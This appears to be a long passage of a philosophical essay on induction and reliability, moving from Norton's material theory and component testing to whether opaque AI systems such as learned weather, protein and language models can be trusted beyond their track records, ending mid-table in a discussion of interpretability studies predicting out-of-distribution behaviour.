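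A Humean can answer that scientists learned the link between charge and attraction from past cases. Cartwright also relies on past cases. In *How the Laws of Physics Still Lie*, an interview in The Philosophers' Magazine, she limits her inductions to what has "proven to work" and calls anything broader a kind of leap of faith. Hume's question of whether the next loaf will nourish us applies to capacities too, since a thing could lose its capacity overnight. In *Capacities, universality and singularity*, a reply to Cartwright, Glennan adds that things can exercise their capacities only in certain contexts, and that their structure usually explains why they have them. Sugar dissolves in water but not in oil, and a chemist who knows the structure of all three can see why. Unlike someone with only a tally of past cases, she can tell where the capacity is likely to fail.

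The same dispute has reached medicine. Russo and Williamson argue that causal claims normally need evidence of both a correlation and a mechanism. They also wrote that a plausible mechanism is evidence that a causal relation is stable, since the mechanism probably operates in many people. But in *Epistemic Causality and Evidence-Based Medicine* (2010), they say that people who make a causal claim about a disease are endorsing certain inferences, such as a prognosis, rather than describing a physical relation. Critics who believe in capacities find this combination unsatisfying. They ask why a mechanism should make the original regularity more secure if it is only a further set of regularities.

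Dragulinescu (2016), in *Mechanisms and Difference-Making*, withdraws his earlier view of extrapolation. He now thinks that combining knowledge of mechanisms with population studies makes extrapolation less difficult, even though researchers have to extrapolate their knowledge of mechanisms too. He would judge how robust a mechanism is by whether it makes a difference to the outcome and how varied the conditions are in which it still does. Researchers can learn this only by observing the mechanism in varied conditions. Those who believe in capacities therefore draw different conclusions from a record, but they still need the record.

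### Bismuth and wax

The reductive argument assumes that we trust each part by the same general rule, that what has always happened will happen again. Norton (2003), in *A Material Theory of Induction*, denies that there is any such rule. He compares inferring that all samples of bismuth melt at 271 °C because some do with inferring that all samples of wax melt at 91 °C because some do. The inferences have the same form, yet chemists accept the first after measuring a few samples, while the second is weak however many samples agree. John Stuart Mill thought that anyone who could explain such differences would have solved the problem of induction.

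Norton's explanation is that bismuth is an element, and samples of an element generally have the same physical properties. Wax can be any of various mixtures of hydrocarbons, so the next sample may be a different mixture. Facts of this kind justify an induction, and they hold only within a particular subject. As he puts it, "All induction is local." Even the fact about elements has exceptions, such as sulphur, which has several forms with different melting points.

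If Norton is right, a part's past performance is rarely the full reason for trusting it. An engineer will trust a steel spring that nobody has ever stretched, because she knows that steel returns to its shape if the load is not too great. Her evidence is a fact about steel, which rests on a vast number of observations of other objects.

Norton agrees that scientists also learned these facts by induction, each with the help of further facts. He argues that this regress is not known to be infinite or harmful, because it only retraces the ordinary reasons scientists give for their beliefs. He leaves open how it ends. A Humean can still say that nothing observed about steel so far settles how it will behave tomorrow, and I do not think Norton refutes this.

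His account does show where to direct the doubt. An engineer can check whether a batch of steel is what its supplier claims, though nobody can check whether nature in general is uniform.

A licensing fact can also hold less widely than people think. After his success with Neptune, Le Verrier noticed that Mercury's orbit also departed slightly from Newton's predictions, and proposed that unseen matter near the Sun was the cause. Nobody found it, and in 1915 Einstein's new theory of gravity accounted for the difference. Newton's theory had an excellent record, but it was slightly wrong that close to the Sun.

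### Ten parts with ten settings each

Even if the reductive view is right and we know only how each part has behaved, we still gain something by testing the parts. Imagine a machine with ten parts, each of which can be in any of ten settings. The machine has ten billion joint states, and a tester who tried one every second would need about 317 years to try them all. Testing the parts separately takes only a hundred tests to cover every setting of every part. If each part always does the same thing in the same setting, those tests show everything the parts can do.

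Real parts fail now and then, so testers have to repeat the tests. Suppose that the ten parts work in series, so that the machine fails if any of them does, and that each part passes 3,000 random trials without a failure. For each part we can use the 3/*n* rule with a stricter level of confidence, which raises the 3 to about 5.3:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.005, so *p* ≈ 5.3/3,000 ≈ 0.18 percent

Each part therefore fails less than 0.18 percent of the time, with 99.5 percent confidence. The chance that any of the ten bounds is wrong is at most 10 × 0.5 = 5 percent, so we can say with 95 percent confidence that the machine fails less than 10 × 0.18 = 1.8 percent of the time. The parts' failures do not have to be independent, because the probability that at least one part fails is never more than the sum of their separate probabilities.

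This bound took 30,000 trials of the parts, but 170 trials of the whole machine without a failure would give the same one. Testing the parts is therefore inefficient for anyone who can run the whole machine in the conditions of use. It is worthwhile when nobody has built the machine yet, or when the machine will run under combinations of settings that a test of the whole did not sample.

The bound of 1.8 percent holds only if each part meets the same mix of settings in use as it did in its trials. To allow for any mix, testers need a separate bound for each of the hundred settings, each at a higher confidence level. About 4,300 clean trials in each setting, or 430,000 altogether, would be enough to guarantee the 1.8 percent bound for all ten billion joint states. No practical test of the whole machine could guarantee the bound for every joint state.

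All these figures also assume that no failure comes from the way the parts affect one another. The ten records cannot support this assumption, because they would be the same even if two of the parts overheated whenever they ran side by side.

### When sound parts fail together

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon described the kind of system for which the assumption is reasonable. His example is a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the temperatures are uneven at first, the cubicles in each room soon reach the same temperature, while the rooms take much longer to even out. For a few hours, we can predict a cubicle's temperature from conditions in its own room. Over several days the other rooms matter too, but only through their average temperatures.

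Simon called such systems *nearly decomposable*. Each part behaves almost independently in the short run, and in the long run it depends on the others only in an aggregate way. The program that adds numbers column by column is an especially simple example, because only a carry passes from one column to the next. Simon expected many complex systems in nature to be nearly decomposable, because they form more easily from smaller parts that are already stable.

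London's Millennium Bridge was not a nearly decomposable system once a crowd was on it. It opened on 10 June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed from side to side. Nothing was wrong with the steel or the pedestrians. When the deck moved slightly, people adjusted their steps to keep their balance, which pushed the deck further. The engineers later sent people across in growing numbers and found that the sway stayed small until about 160 were walking on one span, then grew rapidly. Tests of the deck under a dead weight would not have revealed this, nor would any record of how people walk on solid ground, or even a trial of the whole bridge with a hundred people.

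Pairs of drugs can fail in the same way. Terfenadine relieved hay fever, and ketoconazole treated fungal infections. A liver enzyme normally converts almost all terfenadine into a safer substance, but ketoconazole blocks that enzyme. When Honig and colleagues gave both drugs to six healthy volunteers in 1993, all six had unconverted terfenadine in their blood, and it altered the electrical activity of their hearts. Some patients who took the combination had dangerous disturbances of heart rhythm, and the manufacturer withdrew terfenadine in the United States in 1998. No one could have discovered the danger from the records of each drug taken alone, however long those records were.

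Knowing the mechanisms makes it much easier to search for such interactions. A thousand drugs form 499,500 pairs, far too many for separate trials. But laboratories can pick out the suspicious pairs with only a few tests per drug, which show which enzymes convert it and which ones it blocks. Some of these pairs will turn out to be harmless, as St John's wort and the androgenic steroids seem to be. Other pairs, not picked out, will interact by a route that nobody tested.

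Testers can also limit the search by assuming that most interactions involve only a few parts. The ten-part machine has 45 pairs of parts, and each pair has 100 joint settings, which makes 4,500 combinations instead of ten billion. A single run of the machine tries 45 of them at once. Testing only pairs could miss a failure that needs three parts in particular settings, so testers need some reason to think such failures are rare.

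### Which version of the claim survives?

Two 100-ohm resistors have a total resistance of 200 ohms when joined end to end and 50 ohms when joined side by side. Each resistor's record is the same in both circuits. To predict the total resistance, we also need to know the arrangement and the rule for combining resistances. Cartwright stresses that an exact science needs such rules as much as facts about single causes. In mechanics, the rule is to add forces according to their strengths and directions.

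In some subjects, people cannot get separate records for the parts. Cartwright's example is supply and demand. A higher price leads producers to offer more and buyers to want less, but both happen at once, and economists observe only the resulting quantity. They cannot remove the buyers to see what the producers would do alone.

A defender of the reductive view can reply that rules of combination have track records too. Engineers have been joining resistors for nearly two centuries and would have noticed if the rule had failed. This is correct, and it preserves a modest version of the view, on which everything people know about mechanisms ultimately rests on experience. Neither Cartwright's capacities nor Norton's local facts let us avoid that conclusion.

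The stronger version, that knowing a mechanism is only having a track record for each part, is false. Someone with perfect records for all ten parts but no wiring diagram could not say what the machine does, let alone how often it fails. If she also has the diagram and the rules, she can set a bound on how often it fails across billions of states that nobody has tried, but only if she has evidence that the parts do not disturb one another. She can get some of that evidence by checking what passes between the parts, including heat and vibration that the diagram leaves out, and some by running the assembled machine.

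## Can an opaque system be relied on beyond its record?

A large neural network is a long calculation with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which a computer tunes on example data until the outputs are right. Anyone who has the weights can repeat the calculation, but nobody has a full account of what each part contributes, and people usually cannot say what rule, if any, the steps add up to. Philosophers call such a system *opaque*.

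Scientists and doctors use opaque systems to forecast storms and look for drugs, and philosophers disagree about what justifies this. In this section, a "model" is a computer program that makes predictions.

### Reliability judged from outside

*Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek 2018) adapted Goldman's reliabilism to computer simulations, and *Beyond transparency* (Durán 2025) extends it to machine learning. On this view, called *computational reliabilism*, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, whether or not she knows its steps. Durán understands reliability as a propensity, so an algorithm's past record is only part of the evidence for it.

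Durán looks for the evidence in what he calls reliability indicators. Technical indicators include low error rates and a history of success with the same methods. Scientific indicators concern whether experts took part and whether the algorithm builds in accepted concepts and theories. Social indicators come from what other researchers find when they repeat, test and dispute the results. He thinks good technical performance is necessary but never enough.

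Durán gives the example of a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish people wanted for or convicted of crimes from people with no convictions. Its AUC was 0.954, compared with 0.63 for Epic's sepsis formula in Michigan. When they shuffled the labels at random and retrained the network, its accuracy fell to 48 percent, which suggests that it had not simply memorised the photographs. Durán still thinks nobody is justified in calling a person a criminal on this basis, because the result has no connection to anything known about crime.

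Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West, who teach students to spot misleading uses of data, suggested that the network had learned to detect faint smiles, which were more common in the photographs of people without convictions. If so, it would still score as well on new photographs from the same collections, but not on passport photographs, in which people generally don't smile.

Durán's favourable example is BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical papers and databases. In early 2020 researchers used it to look for existing drugs that might help against Covid-19, and it picked out baricitinib, an arthritis drug. The system contains a map of known relations between genes, diseases and drugs. According to this map, baricitinib blocked proteins that help the virus enter cells and also damped the signals behind inflammation. Other researchers objected that the drug might weaken the body's defences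 against viruses. In 2022 the British RECOVERY trial reported that 12 percent of the hospital patients assigned to baricitinib had died within 28 days, against 14 percent of the others.

Durán imagines a twin system that arrives at the same drug by analysing data with none of this knowledge built in. He would give the twin's answer little credit until trials had confirmed it, and BenevolentAI's answer rather more. But he can distinguish the two systems only because he knows something about how each works. Computational reliabilism requires much less than a full account of an algorithm's steps, but in practice it uses some knowledge of how the system works.

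Durán also accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had a good reputation in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations came close to what local doctors thought best.

### Lithium, asthma and the right question

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended using opaque systems in medicine by pointing out that much of medicine is already opaque. Psychiatrists have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being certain how it works. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge will stand because the causes are well understood, but doctors rarely have that kind of knowledge, and theories have misled them. Surgeons long removed the whole breast and surrounding tissue from cancer patients on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until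 trials showed the theory was false. In another trial, researchers expected beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but those who took them developed the disease more often than those who didn't.

London concludes that properly tested accuracy should count for more than explanation. If an opaque system detects a disease more often than an interpretable one, preferring the interpretable one leads to avoidable deaths, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler systems "a lethal prejudice".

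Critics of opaque systems often cite a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It was more accurate than the alternatives, but it ranked patients with asthma as safer than average because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. The researchers who discovered this chose a less accurate system that they could read and correct. Suppose 5 percent of patients with asthma died with intensive care, 15 percent would have died without it, and 10 percent of other patients died. The network would correctly rank the patients with asthma as safer. But if a hospital used the ranking to decide whom to send home, those patients would lose the intensive care that had made them safer, and their death rate would triple.

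London replies that the network correctly predicted who would die under present care, and that nobody should have used it to decide who most needs care. He would limit each system to the tasks on which it has been tested. He also wants developers to look for the conditions in which it fails, compare it with doctors in prospective trials, and keep checking it afterwards. This is a strong defence of relying on a record, but it doesn't justify going beyond one. A ban on untested uses also works only if people can recognise them, and in the asthma case that required knowing why the death rate was low.

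The comparison with lithium also has a weakness. Lithium is the same substance it was fifty years ago, and patients' bodies have not changed much, but software changes whenever its makers release a new version.

### Neither an instrument nor an expert

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, agrees that scientists can be justified in relying on neural networks, but argues that none of the familiar justifications fits, starting with the record. Developers normally test a network on examples drawn from the same pool as its training data. Networks that score equally well on such a test can behave quite differently in use, and people who cannot see how the networks work have no way to pick the right one. In many subjects, unusual cases are also common enough, taken together, that no test set covers them.

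He then considers instruments such as the Geiger counter, in which a radioactive particle knocks an electron loose in a gas under high voltage, that electron frees others, and the device counts the resulting pulse. People can rely on such an instrument without understanding it, as Galileo relied on his telescope, because a physical process connects the reading to the thing it measures. A network has no such connection, because its output depends on a function it learned in training, and the computer merely carries that function out.

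A simulation also carries out a calculation too long for anyone to check. But its programmers chose the equations and the methods of approximation, and mathematicians know under what conditions these hold. Nobody chose the rule a network follows, so nobody can say where it stops applying.

Duede last compares networks with experts. A physicist who can't follow a proof may still accept the theorem because a respected mathematician vouches for it. This is reasonable because the proof exists and other mathematicians can examine it. Even if a network had reasons for its outputs, Duede argues, nobody could examine them.

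Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI Based Science* that scientists depend on colleagues for what they cannot check themselves, but no colleague understands everything an opaque network has learned in training. *Of opaque oracles* replies that people need good empirical evidence that the network is reliable in a given context, gathered properly by trustworthy researchers, rather than a colleague who understands the network fully.

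Its example is AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In a contest called CASP, competitors predict protein shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published. In the 2020 round, AlphaFold 2's typical error was less than the width of an atom, even though many of the proteins had no close relative among proteins whose shapes were already known.

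Reliabilists can also question whether human experts do any better on Duede's test. London notes that a doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses often cannot say what her judgement is based on, and that people can invent several plausible reasons for a decision after making it.

I think these replies succeed for the contexts in which people have tested a network. CASP is a severe test of predicting the structures of natural proteins, and its results would be just as good a reason to trust AlphaFold 2 if we knew nothing about how it works. The difficulty is knowing how far a "given context" extends. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, accept that extensive testing may make understanding a network less important, but say it is unclear how to judge when the tests are numerous and varied enough.

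An earlier paper by Duede, *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), argues that opacity matters less when people can check an output before they act on it. Doctors could test baricitinib in a trial, for example, but nobody can test a forecast of tomorrow's hurricane that way.

### A new version with an old reputation

Even in a context where a system was tested, its record may describe a version that no longer exists, because developers keep changing their systems. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, gives *dataset shift* as a reason for these changes. This is a mismatch between the data a system learned from and the data it now receives. It can happen when a hospital installs record-keeping software that formats the same information differently, when richer patients move into the neighbourhood, or when a celebrity's diagnosis sends many more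 people to the doctor with the same worry. Developers usually respond by retraining the system on newer data.

Updating a system to fix a problem can make the system worse. Adding training data sometimes lowers accuracy, and changing only the order of the examples can produce a noticeably different network. A doctor who enters the same findings for two patients a month apart may get two different diagnoses because the system was updated in between. Hatherley uses the term *update opacity* for cases where expert users cannot explain why the new version answers the same input differently from the old one.

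An update can do harm even if it makes the system more accurate. Suppose a system is right in 95 percent of cases, and a radiologist has learned where it goes wrong and corrects all its errors, so that together they are always right. A new version is right in 97 percent of cases, but its errors fall where she has learned to trust it. Until she notices, they will be right only 97 percent of the time. Hatherley cites experiments in which teams of people and AI systems got worse after an update and recovered once the people had learned how the new version behaved.

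A reliabilist can answer that each version is a new source and needs its own test. Developers can do some of this testing without looking inside the system, by running both versions on 10,000 old cases and listing every answer that changed. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical software agree with it in advance on what kinds of changes they will make and how they will test them.

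In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) add that users must be able to take in the information. A doctor in an emergency cannot read release notes, and if she got a notice about every small change, she would learn to ignore them all. Ferrario and Hatherley propose that developers set thresholds in advance and tell users only about changes large enough to affect how much they should rely on the system.

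These measures work best for changes that developers make themselves. When the world changes, someone has to notice the errors, which is easy only where the right answers are known soon and early mistakes do little harm. Hatherley also doubts that doctors can settle disagreements with a system by deferring to whichever is more reliable. One may do better across a country and the other on the local population or on patients with a particular disease, which is the reference class problem again.

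### Forecasting without the equations

Weather forecasting is a good way to study how opaque systems perform outside their record, because they can be compared with physics-based models, whose workings people understand. A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into boxes. It uses the laws of motion, heat and gases to calculate how the wind, temperature and pressure in each box will change over the next few minutes, and repeats the calculation until it reaches the day being forecast. A learned weather model starts from the same description of the present, but uses a neural network that typically predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours later in one step.

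Most developers train these networks on ERA5, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' reconstruction of past weather, which uses a physics-based model to fill the gaps between observations. So the networks have learned a good deal of physics indirectly.

The learned models have an excellent record on ordinary weather. In 2023 Google DeepMind compared its GraphCast model with HRES, the European centre's main physics-based forecast, on 1,380 combinations of weather variable, altitude and time ahead, and GraphCast was more accurate on 90 percent of them. Early results for hurricanes were mixed. *Robustness Test for AI Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which learned models often matched or beat the European centre's model on a storm's path but consistently underestimated its winds.

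The same paper reports a test in which one learned model received random numbers instead of a description of the atmosphere. After a few steps the forecast looked smooth and coherent, so a forecaster could not tell from how the map looked that the input had been nonsense.

### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, tested extrapolation directly. They trained several versions of FourCastNet, a learned weather model, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data, and for another they removed every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above worldwide. They then tested each version's forecasts of Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

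The versions were about equally accurate on global weather, but the one trained without strong storms could not forecast the Category 5 storms. It kept predicting storms of about Category 2, according to the University of Chicago, where some of the researchers worked. Category 2 winds reach at most 110 miles an hour, and Category 5 winds start at 157. The force of wind on a wall grows with the square of the wind's speed, so forecasting Category 2 winds for a Category 5 storm understates the force by a factor of at least (157/110)², or about two.

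A developer could not have learned this from FourCastNet's ordinary test score, just as no one could tell from the four-digit sums which adding program used a table. With only the global scores, the developer would have had no reason to prefer one version to the other.

Sun and colleagues also trained versions of the network without the strong storms from either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. Each version kept some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms in the basin where its training data had none. This surprised the researchers, because the network could have inferred each storm's location from the data and learned separate rules for each ocean.

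A real storm produced a similar result. In April 2024, Dubai had about twice the region's highest rainfall in the training data. In *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (2025), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that GraphCast forecast the event accurately eight days ahead, while another learned model, FuXi, underestimated the rain. They attribute GraphCast's success to similar or stronger storms elsewhere in its training data, and found no sign that it had extrapolated from weaker ones. The learned models seem much better at forecasting a familiar kind of storm in a new place than at forecasting one stronger than any in their training data.

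*Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) used a wider sample. It compared HRES with GraphCast, FuXi and a third learned model, Pangu-Weather, on cases where the heat, cold or wind at a location went beyond anything in the 1979 to 2017 data for that month. HRES had smaller errors at nearly every lead time. The learned models forecast record heat as too cool and record cold as too warm, and their errors were larger when the old record was broken by a wider margin.

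This is consistent with GraphCast's 90 percent. Suppose one forecast in a thousand is for a record day. A learned model that is off by 1 degree on ordinary days and 3 degrees on record days has an average error of 1.002 degrees. A physics-based model that is off by 1.2 degrees on ordinary days and 1.5 on record days has an average error of 1.2003. The learned model has a clearly lower average error but twice the error on record days, when the weather can kill people.

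Comparisons like this one can be unfair, because looking only at days when a record fell favours forecasters who habitually exaggerate. But Zhang and colleagues also found that the learned models predicted too few records overall, and that count does not depend on choosing days after the fact.

A better objection is that many learned models were trained to minimize average squared error. When a storm could turn out strong or weak, a forecast somewhere in between has the lowest expected error, so these models would understate even familiar kinds of extremes. This probably explains part of what Zhang and colleagues found. It cannot explain the FourCastNet result, because both versions were trained the same way and differed only in the storms in their training data.

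Newer models avoid the squared-error problem by producing many possible futures instead of one compromise. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) tested three of them, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones, scoring each on how much probability it gave to what then happened. The two models set up for operational use beat the European centre's physics-based ensemble by a larger proportion near cyclones than over the globe as a whole. This is a marked change from the 2025 results, and the claim that learned models are generally worse at dangerous storms no longer holds.

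The new study, however, shows how much better these models have become at forecasting the kinds of storm they were trained on, because their training data included decades of weather with strong cyclones. Whether they could forecast Category 5 storms after training only on weaker ones remains to be tested. The two operational models also kept a range of storm strengths close to that of ERA5, even after further training on finer data. ERA5 averages the wind over boxes about 30 kilometres wide, which understates the peak winds of a compact hurricane, and the models apparently do the same to some extent.

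Physics-based forecasts fail too. In October 2023, Hurricane Otis grew from a tropical storm to Category 5 in about a day and struck Acapulco, and the models had given almost no warning. The laws of motion hold in a storm of any strength, but a computer cannot simulate every cloud. Programmers instead divide the atmosphere into boxes and approximate what happens inside each one, adjusting the approximations to fit past observations. Those approximations can fail in a new kind of storm, just as a neural network can.

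### A drug with nowhere to fit

Drug designers want to know how a small molecule sits in a protein, usually in a pocket on the protein's surface. Since 2024, *co-folding* models such as AlphaFold 3 have predicted the protein's shape and the molecule's position together. Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics of protein-ligand interactions*, tested whether four of these models would change their predictions if the pocket no longer suited the molecule.

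One of their test cases was CDK2, an enzyme that helps control cell division, together with ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. They replaced the amino acids that hold ATP in place with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which left almost nothing to hold it. The models still put ATP in the same position. The researchers then used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that fills the pocket where ATP binds. The predictions were still strongly biased towards the original position, and some had overlapping atoms, which is physically impossible. The University of Basel, where the researchers work, reported that in more than half the cases the models predicted a structure as if the protein had not been altered.

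Defenders of the models can make two fair objections to the test. A co-folding model has to put the molecule somewhere, because the user has specified that the molecule is there, and natural proteins rarely look like these altered ones. Neither point changes the models' record on natural proteins. But drug designers also face altered pockets. Some leukaemias become resistant to the drug imatinib when a single amino acid in the pocket where it binds changes to a bulkier one. A program that places drugs by their resemblance to known cases is likely to be least helpful with such pockets, where its users most need help.

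Older *docking* programs calculate the forces between the molecule and the protein, at least roughly, so they heavily penalise overlapping atoms. *PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2024) compared two of them with five learned methods, and none of the learned methods did better on proteins unlike those in its training data. Within months, AlphaFold 3's developers reported that their learned method placed about 76 percent of the molecules correctly on the same collection of complexes, against 52 percent for a standard docking program that had been given the protein's true shape.

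Physics-based methods did even worse at predicting the shapes of whole proteins. The forces between atoms are well known, but simulating them accurately for long enough takes a great deal of computation, and small errors in the energies add up. No physics-based method came near AlphaFold 2's accuracy in the 2020 contest.

### Leaving out what one wants to test

The FourCastNet experiment weakens the reliabilist case for trusting ordinary test scores, but it also gives reliabilists a method that does not require looking inside the network. Developers could withhold many other kinds of case from training in the same way and build a record of the network's performance on unfamiliar cases.

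Such a record would still cover only the extrapolations that somebody thought to test. Retraining a large model for each one is expensive, and nobody can withhold a kind of event that has never happened. In some subjects, a cheaper method is to make up cases whose answer is certain on other grounds, as with the altered pockets. This requires knowledge of the subject, such as a chemist's knowledge that two atoms cannot occupy the same place.

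Understanding the laws that govern a subject does not guarantee a program that applies them accurately, which is a problem for people who trust only what they understand. Programs based on known laws have their own records, and some are poor. Forecasting models built on the equations of the atmosphere failed to predict how quickly Hurricane Otis would strengthen, and a network trained on known protein structures predicted new ones better than programs based on decades of knowledge about the forces in proteins.

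Rough knowledge of how learned models work is also only partly reliable for predicting where they fail. Anyone who knew that FourCastNet fits a function to past weather could have guessed that it would underestimate storms stronger than any in its training data. The same reasoning would have led them to expect failure in an ocean where the training data had no strong storms, but the model kept some skill there. A forecaster facing a hurricane of unprecedented strength therefore has good reason to give the physics-based forecast more weight for the wind, but not to discard the learned model's forecast of the path.

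## Can the inside of an AI model predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs?

Knowing roughly how learned weather models work lets people predict only some of their failures. More detailed knowledge of a particular network might allow better predictions. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* seek such knowledge by trying to work out which computations inside a network produce its outputs. They usually test a finding by changing part of the network and predicting the effect. A few have instead tried to predict how a network will respond to inputs that differ systematically from those its developers used to train and test it.

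### What researchers can record and change

Most language models are *transformers*, networks that read text as a row of small pieces called tokens. In each layer of a transformer, every token has a list of numbers, its *activations*, which the next layer uses. Information moves between tokens through *attention heads*. For each token, a head gives that token and the ones before it weights that add up to 1, then mixes their numbers in those proportions. Researchers can record all these weights and activations. They can also train a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts something from the activations, such as whether the model's answer is right.

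Recording a network's activations shows which ones accompany an answer, but not which ones produce it. To find that out, researchers change one part of the network and leave the rest alone. In an *ablation*, they disable the part or make its effect uniform, for example by making an attention head give equal weight to every earlier token, and see whether the answers change. In an activation swap, they run the network on two inputs and copy some activations from one run into the other. Suppose one input asks for the capital of France and the other for the capital of Japan. If copying a few activations from the second run into the first changes the answer from Paris to Tokyo, those activations encode which country the question is about.

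### Two rules for brackets

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The networks could use either of two rules. The counting rule accepts a string if it has as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. The two rules gave the same answer on all the training data, and the researchers kept the strings on which the rules disagree for a separate test.

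| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())()` | Accept | Accept | Training |
| `()))` | Reject | Reject | Training |
| `())(()` | Accept | Reject | Unfamiliar test |

The last string has three brackets of each kind, but after the third bracket there have been two closings and only one opening.

The networks had one, two or three layers and differed in a few other settings and in their random starting points. All learned to judge at least 99 percent of familiar strings correctly, but their answers on 1,000 unfamiliar strings varied widely. Sixty-six networks accepted every unfamiliar string, as the counting rule requires, and 61 of these had only one layer. Twenty-eight rejected at least 90 percent, but only three rejected them all, as the nesting rule requires.

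Another 18 networks accepted an unfamiliar string if its first bracket was an opening one, a rule that nobody had intended. They cannot have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because they would have accepted about half of those they should reject. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule was left over from early in training and that the networks had learned to suppress it on familiar strings only. A researcher could have correctly described how these networks handled every familiar string and still made wrong predictions about unfamiliar ones.

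To predict which rule a network would follow, the researchers looked at how much weight each attention head gave to the brackets in familiar strings. They measured this at the marker at the end of the string, where the network produces its verdict. Some heads consistently gave either more or less weight to positions where closings outnumbered openings than to all other positions. The researchers called a head *hierarchical* if it did this on at least 80 percent of the familiar strings that contained both kinds of position. A network with such a head has the information that the nesting rule needs and the counting rule does not.

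A hierarchical head was a good sign that a network leaned towards the nesting rule. None of the one-layer networks had such a head, and none learned the rule. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96 percent of those with a hierarchical head leaned towards nesting, meaning that they rejected most of the unfamiliar strings. However, only 68 percent of the networks that leaned towards nesting had a hierarchical head.

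Li and colleagues also compared this sign with a forecast that ignored the inside of the network and used only its settings, such as its number of layers. They scored each forecast by its AUC, the measure used for the sepsis formula, where guessing scores 0.5. Here, AUC measures how reliably a forecast ranks networks that follow the nesting rule higher than those that do not.

| Basis of the forecast | New networks with familiar settings | New networks with an unfamiliar combination of settings |
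|---|---|---|
| Settings only | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Summary statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |

A forecast based on a network's settings works like a track record, since it predicts that the network will behave as others built the same way have behaved. It was the most accurate forecast when such networks existed. For a combination of layers and training settings that it had not covered, it was little better than a coin toss, while the forecasts based on attention lost only some of their accuracy.

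The researchers observed each new network's attention only on familiar strings. But they could measure how far to trust attention as a sign of a network's behaviour only because they had also tested many other networks on unfamiliar strings. A company that has trained a single large language model has no such group of networks to learn from.

### Signs that do not produce the rule

To test whether the networks used their hierarchical heads to apply the nesting rule, Li and colleagues flattened the attention of every head, so that each token drew equally on all the earlier ones. Two kinds of hierarchical head gave opposite results. *Violation-detecting* heads always give more weight to the positions that break the nesting rule, and flattening made networks with these heads worse at rejecting the unfamiliar strings. *Sign-matching* heads give more weight to those positions only when the string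 ends with too many closings, and otherwise give more weight to the other positions. Networks with these heads followed the nesting rule better after flattening.

So the sign-matching heads, which were much more common, accompanied the nesting rule but interfered with it. A network can apply the rule without them. If an opening bracket counts as +1 and a closing one as −1, a head that weighs all earlier brackets equally outputs their average, which is negative exactly where closing brackets outnumber opening ones. A later layer then only has to detect that a negative value occurred.

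The reversal appeared when the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on the unfamiliar strings, where a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations. But when they sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, which is all a forecaster would have, ablation tended to make both groups worse at applying the nesting rule.

The effect of ablation on familiar strings also poorly predicted its effect on unfamiliar ones. Flattening lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the correlation between the two effects across networks was just 0.24. A researcher who ran the ablation only on familiar strings would have concluded that attention hardly mattered. Li and colleagues suggest that the networks contain backup routes that make up for the loss on familiar strings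 but are unreliable on others.

A revised version of the paper adds 79 larger networks that turn English statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a network that moves the first auxiliary verb produces nonsense beginning "Doesn't my dog", while one that moves the main verb's auxiliary produces a correct question. In the training sentences the first auxiliary was always the main one, so both rules gave perfect results. The presence of heads that gave weight to the main auxiliary in familiar sentences predicted which networks would apply the correct rule to unfamiliar ones, with an AUC of 0.76. Ablating these heads changed almost nothing, on familiar or unfamiliar sentences. Li and colleagues therefore call the reversal in the bracket networks "a proof of existence" rather than a general result.

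### Checking whether the usual steps took place

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, began with parts of a model that produce its answer. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters, on five tasks for which earlier research had found at least part of the mechanism. They made two kinds of change to each task that lowered the model's accuracy without changing the correct way to solve it.

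| Task | What the model has to do | Changes |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | Name the person mentioned only once in a sentence | Chinese names; a reworded story |
| PriceTag | Say whether a price lies between two others | A different currency sign; typing errors |
| RAVEL | Name the country a city is in | A different language; misleading examples |
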